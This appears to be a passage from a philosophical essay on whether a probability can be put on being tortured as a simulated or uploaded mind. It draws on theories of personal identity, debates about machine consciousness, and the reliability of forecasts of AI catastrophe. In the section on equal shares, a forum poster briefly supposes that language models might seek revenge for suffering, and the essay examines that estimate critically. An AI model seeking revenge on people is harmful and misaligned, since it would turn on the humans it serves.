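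Bostrom set this problem aside in his original paper and now proposes to use densities. The method is to draw a sphere around a chosen point, work out what fraction of the observations inside it are of the relevant kind, and see what value that fraction approaches as the sphere grows without limit. For people who may be simulated, he centres the sphere on the computer at the bottom level of reality that ultimately runs the simulation. He argues that scientists need some such measure anyway, because if an infinite universe contains every possible human observation somewhere, no theory predicts anything unless some observations are more typical than others.

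The need is real, but it doesn't show that his measure is correct. The fraction may never converge as the sphere grows, and even if it does, a region of a different shape might give a different value. Adlam goes further, arguing that the infinite case only exposes a problem that already exists in a finite universe. Counting individuals comes naturally to us there, but she thinks this doesn't prove that reason requires it, any more than the naturalness of a sphere proves that reason requires us to use one.

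### From being simulated to being tortured

Suppose somebody resolved all of this and established that I have a 0.2 chance of being simulated. To get the risk that simulators will torture me, I would have to multiply 0.2 by the chance that they will torture me if I am simulated. If that chance is one in a million, the risk is one in 5 million, and if it is one in ten, the risk is one in 50. I invented these two chances of torture, but the simulation argument gives no reason to prefer either.

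Dr. Evil can assign a probability to being tortured because indifference gives him a one-half chance of being Dup, and the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, has told him what it will do to Dup. We have had no such message. Counting simulated people would help if we knew what proportion of those with experiences like ours go on to be tortured, but to find that out we would need to know the simulators' aims. Schwarz points out that we have no such knowledge in advance, and his point applies whether or not one accepts his view of simulations.

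If we are simulated, then every toothache and every prison beating so far has happened inside a computer. The ordinary risk of torture would then be a risk of torture in a simulation, but it would be no larger than before. People who fear being tortured in a simulation are worried that the simulators will depart from the usual course of events to hurt them. Bostrom thinks that simulators could edit people's brain states or step in to stop a simulated civilisation from using too much computing power, so they could presumably do this too, but that isn't evidence that they would want to. He advises people to live, to a first approximation, as they would if they weren't simulated, and mentions brushing your teeth and being kind to people and animals.

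An uneventful life so far is some evidence against simulators who interfere early and often, but much weaker evidence against simulators who wait, since their victims' lives would also have been uneventful so far.

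## Whether the person tortured would be you

Dr. Evil's duplicate already existed when the message arrived, so Dr. Evil could wonder which of the two he was. Most people who fear uploading are worried about copies that don't exist yet. Before they can estimate the probability that they will be tortured, they have to say what would make a future copy the same person as them.

Suppose a clinic scans your brain on Monday and you go home unharmed. On Tuesday it runs three copies from the scan, each of which remembers lying down in the scanner. On Wednesday somebody tortures only one of the copies. You know the whole plan on Monday morning. Assume for now that the copies are conscious. How likely is it that you will be tortured?

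Somebody will certainly be tortured, but that doesn't settle whether it will be you. If you bet on Monday that you will be tortured, then on Thursday the person in your house will say that the bet lost and the victim will say that it won. Both will remember placing it. A bookmaker who knew every fact about all four bodies and minds still couldn't pay out without a rule for deciding which of them is you. If there is no such rule, "I will be tortured" may be neither true nor false, and it is unclear what a credence of 0.25 would be about.

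Philosophers have proposed several rules, and they give very different numbers.

| View | What it assumes | Risk if you survive the scan | Risk if the scan kills you |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | You go where your living brain or body goes | 0 | 0 |
| Closest continuer | You are whichever later being is most closely related to you | 0 | Unclear, because three copies tie |
| Equal division | You continue equally as each successor, and they share your expectations between them | 1/4 | 1/3 |
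| Every successor is you | One person can live several lives at once | 1 | 1 |
| No fact | Nothing settles who is you | No number | No number |

On the view that every successor is you, "I will be tortured" and "I will be left in peace" both have a probability of 1. These probabilities can add up to 2 without breaking any rule of probability, because on this view both things happen to you.

### Two descriptions of one procedure

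People's intuitions about these cases depend heavily on how the cases are described. In *The Self and the Future*, Williams (1970) described one procedure in two ways and found that the two descriptions led to opposite conclusions about whose torture to fear.

In the body-swap version, a machine extracts the information from two people's brains, A's and B's, and puts each person's information into the other's brain. The person who wakes in B's body has A's memories and character, and the person who wakes in A's body has B's. Before the swap, the experimenter announces that afterward one of the two will get $100,000 and the other will be tortured, and asks A and B to choose selfishly which body gets the money and which gets the torture.

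Suppose A asks for the money to go to B's body, but the experimenter tortures that body instead. The person in it will protest that he made his choice to avoid this. If A had instead asked for the money to go to A's own body, and the experimenter had agreed, the person in B's body would have to admit that he got what he chose, though not what he wanted. These reactions make sense if A and B have changed bodies, so it seems that A should worry about what happens to B's body.

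In the captor version, my captor tells me that he will torture me tomorrow. He adds that by then I will have forgotten the warning, that I will have forgotten my whole life, and that I will have false memories copied from another living person. None of this comforts me, because I could go mad, believe that I was George IV, and still be in agony. Yet the captor has described what happens to A in the body swap and left out most of what happens to B.

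Williams thought this fear was based on a sound principle: I can still suffer whatever my state of mind at the time, unless that state rules out pain altogether, as unconsciousness does. He contrasted this with a phobia. If I am terrified of heights and learn that I will be on a mountain tomorrow, but cured of the phobia, I no longer have the same reason to be afraid. But no change in my beliefs or character would make torture much less nasty.

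He then looked for a point at which A should stop being afraid. The captor could give A amnesia, change A's character, add invented memories, model the memories on B's, or copy them from B's brain while leaving B unchanged. A would surely fear being tortured after amnesia, and none of the later changes seems big enough to remove the fear. The only step left in the body swap is to put A's memories into B, which makes no difference to what happens in A's body.

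The captor version gives less support than it appears to for the view that, under the clinic's plan, you would go where your body goes and so be safe at home. Williams's principle is about what can't remove a reason for fear. Even if losing your memories can't remove it, a copy's having all of them might still give you a reason to fear for the copy. In the body swap, A has to favour one body over the other only if a person can't wake up in both. Williams noticed that the swap is convincing partly because the experimenter chose a tidy arrangement. He wrote that we would find it even harder to know what to say if the experimenter had produced two people with A's memories.

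The captor version may not support the view that I go where my body goes. In *Williams on the Self and the Future*, Ninan (2021) adds another version, in which the captor tells me that I will keep my memories and character but wake up in a strange body, where he will torture me. I can follow this story too, and it is just as frightening. The machine does the same thing in both versions, but in this one I leave my body. Ninan concludes that imagining the procedure from the inside supports the simple view, on which facts about bodies, brains and memories don't settle who is who. He does not claim that the simple view is true. He treats our ability to follow a story as some evidence that the story is possible, though further argument could overturn that evidence.

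Some people frighten themselves by imagining that they wake up inside the computer. However vivid the scene is, it assumes that the person waking up is them, and they could just as easily imagine waking up at home on Wednesday.

Williams was also dissatisfied with the answer that there is no fact about whether the victim would be me. If I know that somebody will hurt one of five people, including me, I feel both fear and hope, and both make sense because the victim will turn out either to be me or not. If there is no fact about whether the victim is me, it will never turn out either way, and I can't prepare myself for a pain that is only ambiguously mine. He thought it even worse to settle the matter by convention, as lawyers might settle who owns a much-altered piece of property, because deciding what to call somebody gives me no reason to stop being afraid. He ended by suggesting, without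 much confidence, that a selfish A should let the pain be inflicted on B's body, though he admitted that this would be risky.

### When one person becomes two

Williams's talk of risk assumes that A could get the answer wrong. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) agreed that people naturally believe this, but thought it came from misunderstanding memory and anticipation, and from projecting features of our self-concern onto the facts. He admitted that he couldn't disprove the belief that questions about one's own identity must always have an answer, but could only make it seem implausible.

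His account of memory weakens the evidence from the body-swap version. He argued that when I seem to remember an experience, the memory doesn't show that I had it. I assume that I did, and the assumption is safe because I don't in fact have other people's memories. If I had them, I would have to think "someone, probably I, did that." The clinic's victim will seem to remember booking the scan, and this apparent memory will depend on your having booked it, but that doesn't settle whether the victim is you.

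Parfit's main example, which he took from David Wiggins, is division. Surgeons put each half of my brain into a new body, and both of the resulting people have my character and apparent memories. People have survived with half a brain, so I would presumably have survived if only one of the transplants had worked. Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" The two people are exactly alike at first, so nothing makes me one rather than the other. It is also awkward to call both of them me, since they could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other. If we say instead that the two people together make up a third, we have to ask whether a duel between them would involve three people.

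He concluded that the question about identity need not have an answer, just as there may be no answer to whether England was the same nation after 1066. He thought this doesn't matter, because a person's relation to each of the people who result from division contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. He compared thinking of division as death to thinking of taking a drug that doubles your lifespan as death. The only difference is that after division the extra years run at the same time.

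That is good news about survival, but it makes the clinic's plan alarming. If each copy has the relation to you that matters, you have as much reason to dread the victim's torture as you would have to dread being tortured yourself in an ordinary week. The comfortable lives of the other three don't reduce that reason. Parfit's comparison with the drug also counts against the figure of one quarter. If a drug gave you extra years and you knew somebody would torture you during some of them, you wouldn't describe this as a one-in-four chance of torture.

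The argument may not apply to uploads. In Parfit's example, each of the resulting people has half of the original brain, whereas the clinic's scanner doesn't transfer any tissue. In *Personal identity, substantial change, and the significance of becoming*, Otsuka (2018) argues that it is rational to anticipate the experiences of a person who results from your division, but not those of a replica. On this view, if the copies are replicas, you have no reason to anticipate the victim's pain, though you may still want to prevent it. Parfit thought that most of what matters is psychological continuity, which requires later mental states to depend causally on earlier ones. A good scan could preserve this dependence. The disagreement is over whether the causes also have to run through living tissue.

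Parfit and Williams disagree more directly about very long torture. Parfit distinguished psychological connectedness from continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, while continuity needs only an overlapping chain of such links. A copy that ran for a thousand years would still be continuous with you at the end but might have almost no direct links to you. If connectedness matters more, as Parfit suggested, you have less reason to fear torture in the copy's last century than in its first week. In Williams's example of the captor, total amnesia before the torture does nothing to reduce the fear, which makes Parfit's suggestion hard to believe. Parfit's view seems more convincing for ambitions and friendships, which depend on a person's character and memories, than for pain.

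### Scans, replacements and reconstructions

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) applies these arguments to computers. He calls the view that the upload is the same person as the original "optimistic" and the view that it is a different person "pessimistic". Somebody who fears being tortured as an upload would find the pessimistic view more reassuring, since the person tortured would not be them.

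His argument for pessimism begins with a scan like the clinic's, which leaves the original unharmed. He calls the original BioDave and the copy DigiDave. It is natural to think that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends because he is Dave, and that DigiDave is somebody else. If DigiDave is somebody else while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. So Dave doesn't survive a destructive scan.

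The argument for optimism begins with gradual uploading. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with circuits that do the same job. It is hard to believe that any of these operations ends Dave's life, especially if they replace one neuron at a time. If none of them does, the wholly artificial system after 100 months is Dave. It doesn't seem to matter in principle whether the replacement takes months, hours or minutes. A destructive scan is just the fastest case, where everything is replaced at once, so Dave survives that too.

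These conclusions contradict each other, so at least one of the arguments must be unsound. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat a scan like the clinic's as a division, so that Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave. The pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. Many people would say that a ship survives if somebody replaces its planks one at a time, but that a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive uploading, though he would hesitate before undergoing it. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, which he calls the safest method, so people uploaded this way would have the least reason to hope that the torture victim would be somebody else.

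If the clinic's scan kills you, a bodily theorist thinks that you die on Monday and that nobody tortures you on Wednesday. A closest-continuer theorist thinks that if the clinic runs only one copy, that copy is now you, and you suffer when somebody tortures it. On this theory, Müller's dying patient, who has one simulated successor and no surviving body, would also count as waking up. If you were still alive at home, the same copy would be someone else. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside circumstances in this way. If the clinic runs three equally good copies, the theory also needs a rule for ties.

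Existing theories of identity can be applied to reconstruction from records. Someone who thinks Dave survives as DigiDave while BioDave is alive will naturally think a person can also survive as a mind that an AI later rebuilds from brain scans. A closest-continuer theorist may agree once the original body is gone. Chalmers thinks much the same options plausibly apply to other records, such as writings and videos. He imagines a superintelligent AI that can use them to rebuild something close to a functional copy of the person. The more the AI had to invent, the less reason a psychological theorist would have to call the result the same person.

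### Where one quarter comes from

Equal division is hard to justify on Monday, though it seems a natural compromise. Suppose the clinic changes its plan so that all four of you wake on Wednesday in identical rooms, before the torture begins. Each of you can wonder which of the four you are, and Elga's indifference principle gives each a credence of one quarter in being the intended victim. A bodily theorist can accept this and still answer 0 on Monday, because they know then which body they have and expect to keep it. On Wednesday they can't tell whether they are in that body, so the one quarter reflects ignorance that begins only after the copying.

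The philosopher David Lewis (not the Lewis who wrote about verification) had a view that might justify it earlier. As Parfit explains it, Lewis held that when a person divides, there were two people from the beginning, who shared all their stages up to the division. If this extends to scans, four people already share your brain on Monday. "Which of them am I?" is then a question about people who exist now, and indifference gives a probability of one quarter that you are the victim. However, all four think the question with the same brain, and it is hard to see how that one thought could be about only one of them. They also share the present stage, which is connected to the victim's future by the relation that matters. So each of them seems to have Parfit's reason to dread the torture, including the three who escape it.

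One could instead defend the number as a guide to action. Tappenden (2010), in *Expectancy and rational action prior to personal fission*, considers the view that a person about to divide should expect to experience every outcome, simultaneously but separately. He argues that, with some qualification, this person can still reasonably act as if they faced alternative outcomes with precise probabilities. On an equal split, you could then decide about the scan as you would about a one-in-four risk, even though all four outcomes happen.

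The probability also depends on the order in which the clinic makes the copies. Suppose it runs one copy on Tuesday morning, so that you and the copy each get one half, and makes two more from that copy in the afternoon. The copy's half is now shared among three, so the risk is 1/6 instead of 1/4, although the same four people are there on Wednesday. The clinic could also run 96 additional copies at the start and treat them well. This would reduce your risk to 1/100, but the victim would be tortured for just as long.

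### Spreading credence over the theories

Somebody who can't decide between the theories could give each of them some credence and take an average. Suppose you give 0.4 to the bodily view, 0.2 to equal division, 0.2 to the view that every successor is you, and 0.2 to the view that there is no fact. (These figures are invented.) The first three contribute

$$0.4\times 0+0.2\times\tfrac14+0.2\times 1=0.25.$$

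If the scan kills you, equal division gives 1/3 instead of 1/4, and the total rises to about 0.27. Most of that total comes from the view that every successor is you, so your confidence in that view affects the result much more than whether you count three successors or four.

The contribution of the remaining 0.2 is harder to determine. J. Robert G. Williams (2014), in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, points out that a theory on which some claim is indeterminate is incomplete until it says what attitude people should have to the claim. If they should disbelieve it, your total stays at 0.25. If they should be half confident in it, the total rises to 0.35. If they should suspend judgement, there is no total. Leaving out the indeterminacy view and rescaling the others gives about 0.31, but ignores a view that you think has a one-in-five chance of being right.

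Disbelieving both "I will be tortured" and "I won't be tortured" would cause a further problem, because both credences would be 0 and standard probability theory requires them to add up to 1. J. Robert G. Williams shows how to revise the rules for many logics that allow claims to be neither true nor false. Each claim gets a number for how confident an all-knowing being should be in it. If survival comes in degrees, this number could be 0.7 for "that copy is me". A credence of 0.7 would then not express ignorance, since the all-knowing being would have it too.

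In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which Chalmers reports, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, 17% a biological one, and 12% a view on which identity is a further fact. The survey didn't ask about uploading, but it did ask about a machine that rebuilds a person from new matter, and 38% favoured calling this survival and 31% death. These figures are a reason not to be sure of either answer, but they don't give the probability that a theory is true, so they can't be used as the weights. The question about the machine also doesn't cover a case with three copies and a surviving original.

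Averaging makes sense only if there is a fact about identity to be unsure of. Even then, it combines the bodily theorist's 0, which is a claim about what will happen to you, with the one quarter, which may only be advice about how to act.

### Degrees of concern

If Parfit is right that identity isn't what matters, you could ask how much self-interested concern you should have for the victim, rather than whether the victim is you. You could express that concern as a weight from 0, meaning none, to 1, meaning as much as you have for your own future. If you gave a copy of yourself a weight of 0.3, ten hours of torture for the copy would count, from your selfish point of view, like three hours for you. If the torture were only possible, you would also multiply by the probability that it happens, which is an ordinary forecast.

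The weights don't have to add up to 1. You could give 1 to yourself at home and 0.3 to each copy, or follow Parfit and give full weight to everybody who has the relation that matters. Making more copies then doesn't reduce your concern for the victim. A weight that depends only on your relation to the victim also stays the same if the scan kills you. If you require the weights to be equal and add up to 1, you get 1/4 and 1/3 again, and you also have an odd reason to make more happy copies. Adlam suggests that a credence about which exact duplicate you are merely reflects how much you care about each, which fits this use of the numbers well.

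An advantage of this approach is that people can find out their weights by asking themselves what they would trade. The approach is also compatible with ordinary compassion for a victim whose weight is 0.

But a frightened person usually wants to know what to expect. Williams considered a similar proposal, that I might feel ambivalent concern for someone when it is unclear whether he is me, as I might for a treasured object after a puzzling transformation. He objected that this treats the sufferer as clearly someone else, when the difficulty is that he may be me. A weight of 0.3 has the same defect, because nobody will feel three-tenths of the pain. The method also doesn't show that 0.3 is correct. Two people could agree on all the facts and choose weights of 0 and 1, and neither could show that the other had made a mistake. The weights are useful for making decisions about copies, but they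 shouldn't be reported as the probability of being tortured.

### Whether the copies feel anything

So far we have assumed that the copies are conscious. If they feel nothing, there is no victim, and your risk in the clinic's plan is 0 on every view that gives a probability. Uncertainty about whether the copies are conscious is separate from uncertainty about whether they would be you. An identical twin, for example, is conscious and has a brain much like yours, but is a different person.

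Biological theorists of consciousness hold that only living systems can be conscious, while functionalists hold that a computer with the right causal organisation can be too. Chalmers favours functionalism and supports it with the case of gradual uploading, in which a patient's neurons are replaced one at a time by artificial parts. Each part does exactly what the neuron did, so the patient goes on behaving normally. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would either vanish suddenly or fade. Sudden disappearance would mean that replacing a single tiny component took the patient from full consciousness to none. Fading would mean that a patient who had lost, say, all experience of colour would go on sincerely describing the sunset and notice nothing wrong. Chalmers finds both very implausible and concludes that the patient stays conscious throughout.

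A biological theorist can accept one of these odd results, and Chalmers admits that nobody can measure consciousness in a way that would settle the dispute. His argument also assumes that computers can reproduce everything relevant that neurons do. It gives much less support to the claim that a crude upload, with gaps filled by guesswork, would feel anything.

The simplest way to include this doubt is to multiply by your credence that the copies are conscious. If that is 0.8 (another invented figure), the earlier 0.25 becomes 0.2. But this may count the same doubt twice, since some people favour the bodily view partly because they suspect that a computer copy wouldn't have a mind. You can avoid this by choosing your credences in the theories of identity on the supposition that the copies are conscious. If you then give each of the four views 0.25, and count the view that there is no fact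 as contributing nothing, the average is about 0.31. Multiplying by 0.8 brings the risk back to 0.25.

People who fear they are already simulated don't need to make this adjustment. They know they are conscious, so if they are in a simulation, its inhabitants can feel pain.

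## Whether a number without a track record means anything

A weather forecaster who says "20%" can look back at all the other days with that forecast and see whether it rained on about a fifth of them. A figure such as 0.2 for your risk of being tortured as an upload can't yet be checked this way, because nobody has ever run a human upload. The arithmetic behind the figure may be faultless, but it is less clear what 0.2 means without a track record.

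### Choosing what to count

On the frequency account, the probability of an event is the proportion of similar cases in which it happens. Somebody has to choose which cases count as similar, and the chosen group is called the reference class. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) takes an example from the Victorian logician John Venn. John Smith is a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, and we want the probability that he will live to sixty-one. Fifty-year-old Englishmen survive at one rate and consumptives at another, and Smith belongs to both groups. Narrowing the class to people exactly like him doesn't help, because that leaves only Smith, and the proportion who live to sixty-one can then only be zero or one.

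The obvious reference class for our question is uploads made from human brains, but none exist. Possible substitutes include prisoners, laboratory animals, stolen data files and video game characters. Prisoners and laboratory animals resemble uploads because they can suffer and can't leave, while data files and game characters resemble them because they are easy to copy and their owners can do what they like with them. The choice of class greatly changes the estimate, since players kill game characters by the million and many prisons go for years without torturing anybody. We have no past cases to show which resemblance matters more.

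Hájek's main claim is that people can't escape this problem by adopting a different account of probability. If a probability is only a person's degree of belief, constrained only by the rules of probability, we don't have to choose a class, but we also have no reason to let the number guide us. If we add that beliefs should fit the evidence, we have to say which evidence, and so we again have to decide how to classify the case. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. Another philosopher had proposed that doctors treat the probability for a particular patient as a credence, and Devanesan replied that the doctor must still decide which objective considerations should shape it.

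Hájek proposes that every probability is conditional. The probability that Smith will live to sixty-one given that he is English can differ from the probability given that he has tuberculosis, without contradiction, and there is no probability of his living to sixty-one apart from such conditions. In the same way, the probability of torture given that a regulated company holds the file can differ from the probability given that a thief holds it. This removes the puzzle about which number is the real one, but Hájek concedes that it doesn't tell a person which condition to use when deciding what to believe.

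*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone making predictions about many individuals at once, though they can't solve it for one individual. A life insurer can use that result, but nobody forecasting how uploads will be treated can use it yet.

### A bet that somebody can settle

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, writing in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a few years later, tied probability to betting instead. On Ramsey's account, we measure a credence by what a person would trade. Suppose someone doesn't mind whether they get $A$ for certain or take a gamble that pays $B$ if a claim is true and $C$ if it is false. Their credence in the claim is then

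$$\frac{A-C}{B-C},$$

where the letters stand for how much the person values each result. Someone who values money evenly and would exchange 30p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and nothing otherwise, has a credence of 0.3 in rain.

A bet can be made on a single event, so it needs no reference class. But it does need a deadline, such as 2200, and a judge with access to private machines. A person who bets on their own torture would also win while inside a machine that someone else controls, where £100 would be of little use to them. Life insurance also pays out when the insured person can't use the money, so people name a beneficiary.

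We would learn little from even a well-designed bet of this kind. If money grows at 3% a year, £100 in 2200 is worth about 58p today. A ticket that pays £100 if somebody has tortured an upload by then is worth about half a penny to a person with a credence of 1 in 100, and practically nothing to a person with a credence of 1 in 10 million. Neither has much reason to trade, so the market price would hardly reflect the difference between their credences. If the ticket paid only when the upload is *me*, the judge, like the clinic's bookmaker, would also have no rule for paying out.

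We can avoid using money by asking about preferences instead. Would I rather win a prize if somebody tortures an upload before 2200, or if I draw the one red ball from an urn of 1,000? I could find my credence by changing the number of balls until I had no preference. Most people could answer such questions if pressed. But their answers would show how confident they are, and we would need a further argument to show that the answers are also a good guide to what will happen.

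### Obeying the rules without knowing anything

De Finetti showed that somebody whose credences break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose I have a credence of 0.3 that somebody will torture an upload before 2200 and 0.9 that nobody will. I would pay 30p for a ticket that pays £1 in the first case and 90p for one that pays £1 in the second. I would then have spent £1.20 and would get back £1 whatever happens.

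The rules protect me only from this kind of loss. I could pick a number between 0 and 1 at random, adopt it as my credence that I will be tortured, and assign the remainder to my not being tortured. No bookmaker could exploit me, because the two credences add up to 1. But they would carry no information about the future of computing, since I would have adopted whatever number I picked.

The usual reply, that evidence will correct a bad starting point, works for coins because anyone can keep tossing them, but it doesn't work for future torture. Suppose one person starts with a credence of 0.9 that the torture will happen and another starts with 1 in 10 million. Both then learn something that is ten times more likely to be observed if the torture will happen than if it won't. The first person's credence rises to about 0.99 and the second's to about 1 in a million. The second person would need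 seven independent pieces of evidence that strong to reach even odds. Nobody has found even one about torturers' motives, so people who start far apart on that question will stay far apart even if they follow the rules of probability perfectly.

### Equal shares

People without evidence often fall back on the indifference principle. In an online discussion of s-risks, a frightened poster noticed that language models sometimes claim to be in pain, and wondered whether they might one day want revenge. The poster didn't know how likely the suffering or the wish for revenge was, so gave each a 50% chance and multiplied them to get a risk of 25%.

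The second 50% has to be the chance that the models want revenge given that they suffer. Even then, the 25% is only the chance that they both suffer and want revenge, and it leaves out whether they could take revenge and whether they would choose torture. Another participant declined to use the 50% figures because he had spent a long time studying consciousness in the brain and how language models work. He was 99% sure that nobody had yet built an AI that really suffers. But his own estimates also weren't stable. In a sum comparing expected pleasure with expected suffering, he first put the chance of many people being tortured for eternity at one in a million or one in a billion. A few messages later, he put suffering risks at more than one in a hundred. The later figure may cover milder outcomes, but nobody had produced any data in between.

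The deeper trouble with the 25% is that it depends on how the poster divided up the possibilities. The same is true of the four-step route from a brain scan to torment. Here are some ways to share credence equally:

| How someone divides the possibilities | Credence in torture |
|---|---|
| Tortured, or not tortured | 1/2 |
| Never run, run and treated well, or run and tortured | 1/3 |
| The process fails at the first, second, third or fourth step, or ends in torture | 1/5 |
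| Four yes-or-no questions in a row, with an equal split on each | 1/16 |

The last two rows describe the same steps, and neither result is based on any fact about brains, companies or sadists. But someone who asks where the process will end gets a result more than three times as high as someone who asks about each step in turn.

A commenter on another forum post used the principle to reach the opposite extreme. The discussion was about whether we might be in a simulation that tests whether an AI would spare its creators. The commenter accepted that the chance of our being in some simulation was above zero, but argued that a simulation could have infinitely many purposes, so dividing the chance equally among them gives zero for each. The other person objected that this requires infinitely many purposes that are about equally plausible, and asked for three. The commenter instead offered a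 formula in which the simulation tests any kind of being for its willingness to do anything to anyone. This does generate endless purposes, but as the other person pointed out, a simulation to find out whether pets will refrain from biting their owners isn't very plausible.

The objection is right, and giving each purpose a chance of zero causes the same problem as it does with infinitely many people, because the purposes together would then have no chance, although the commenter had just said that they do. Someone could instead give half of the original chance to the most plausible purpose, a quarter to the next, an eighth to the next, and so on. Every purpose would then have some chance, and the chances would add up to the original one, but the person would have to rank the purposes, which the indifference principle was supposed to make unnecessary. And someone who applied that principle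 to just two options, "to torture the inhabitants" and "anything else", would give torture half of the original chance.

We can divide credence among the six faces of a die, or between the two men in Elga's Dr. Evil case, but the possible fates of an upload have no natural units to divide it among.

### What a range allows

If the evidence doesn't justify a single number, one can give a range of values, which philosophers call imprecise probability. The commenter who contrasted 0.5 for a fair coin with 0.5 ± 0.3 for an election in an unfamiliar country was moving towards this idea. The difference affects how I would bet. I would pay up to 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if the coin lands heads, and sell one for anything above 50p. On a common version of the imprecise view, I would pay up to 20p for a similar ticket on the election and sell one for 80p or more, but between those prices I needn't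 do either.

However, the commenter's reason for the ±0.3 is that someone who knew the country might do better. That fits a slightly different idea, that my credence is 0.5 but would change a lot if I learned more, whereas no expert on coins could change my credence about a fair toss. Someone can accept this difference and still insist on a single number in both cases. The case for a real range is stronger when, as with Weatherson's uncertain propositions, a person can't find any good reason to choose 0.5 over 0.4.

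Both ideas apply to the torture of uploads. The illustrative step-by-step estimate ran from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100. If a person's credence covers that whole range, they can conclude that the torture is less likely than rolling a double six (1 in 36). They can't say whether it is more or less likely than being dealt four of a kind in a five-card poker hand (about 1 in 4,165). They also can't call the risk negligible, or take the middle of the range and say the risk is "about half a percent".

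Choosing the middle of the range would bring back the problem of equal shares. If every probability between the two ends is equally likely to be right, the average is about 1 in 200. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, the average is about 1 in 1,150. In that case, the stretch from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million gets as much weight as the stretch from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The range gives no reason to prefer either average.

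A range can still be enough for a decision. In a comment on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, a doctoral student researching how to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe proposed starting with the thresholds at which decisions would change, because people care about such a probability only when it affects a particular decision. If a precaution is worthwhile only when the risk is above 1 in 50, someone with this range can skip it. If it is worthwhile even at 1 in 10 million, they should take it. A precaution that becomes worthwhile at 1 in 5,000 is harder to decide on, because the range includes values above and below that.

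The lower end of the range should be near 0 but not exactly 0, because under Bayes' theorem no evidence can raise a credence of 0. Evidence that is ten times as probable if torture will happen as if it won't would turn a range of 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 into one of about 1 in a million to 9 in 100. The upper end also needs a defence, because the 1 in 100 came from multiplying four invented inputs and is only as good as the judgment that none of them should be higher.

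### Probabilities of AI catastrophe

People have argued most fiercely about numbers like these when discussing the risk that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count past cases, but they think there is no suitable reference class for extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids should hit because they have observed thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance. That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which they describe as feelings dressed up as numbers.

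In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people trained in forecasting methods or with excellent records in earlier tournaments) spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too low to distinguish from zero on a graph.

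Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions can't show whose forecasts of rare events to trust. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, whose questions have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. G therefore overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but this hardly affects G's average score. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would score better than G under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

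These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If F and G answered the same 100,000 questions, about 1,000 would have a true probability below 1%. Around 5 of those events would happen, while G's forecasts would imply 10, so the error would start to become detectable. A tester who asked only about rare events would need roughly 1,000 of them to detect it. The claim that nobody can detect this kind of error is therefore too strong for a forecaster who never goes below 1%, but it is much closer to true for the smallest risks, because distinguishing 1 in a million from 1 in 10 million would take several million comparable events.

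The scoring rules may also encourage forecasters to avoid low numbers. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0 to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, while one who says 1% when the truth is one in a million loses almost nothing. Some developers of automated forecasters seem to have noticed this. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, which combines several analyses from Metaculus, a survey of bots in an autumn 2025 tournament found that capping predictions at a maximum and minimum was the feature that best separated the more successful winners from the rest (correlation 0.48). Capping is a good tournament tactic, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 million.

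### Replies

A product manager at Metaculus answered in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that explicit probabilities make forecasters accountable, since people can track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they complement scenarios and qualitative predictions. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, which routinely assigns credences to one-off events. This second reply largely misses their argument, because they accept probabilities for unique events in principle and object that these particular ones lack adequate justification for use in public policy.

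A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a better objection, asking how they could be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if the forecasts are so unreliable. The reader agreed that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but added that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to justify a government policy, but it doesn't make a low estimate of the risk any better supported than a high one.

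Another reader doubted that the number had a clear meaning. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and we were certain to divert it, the probability of an impact would be about zero, but we would still need to divert it. So we have to ask how likely the disaster is if nobody acts. That is easy to define for asteroids but not for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. The torture of uploads has the same ambiguity. A probability that assumes no laws, encryption or police is much higher than one that assumes people will protect brain scans at least as well as bank accounts, so anybody who quotes a figure should say what it assumes.

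### How forecasters do on rare and distant events

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, covers the 38 of 172 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been resolved. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and specialists 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. They easily beat an educated sample of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicts no change, or another that extends the current trend. The institute thinks this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen.

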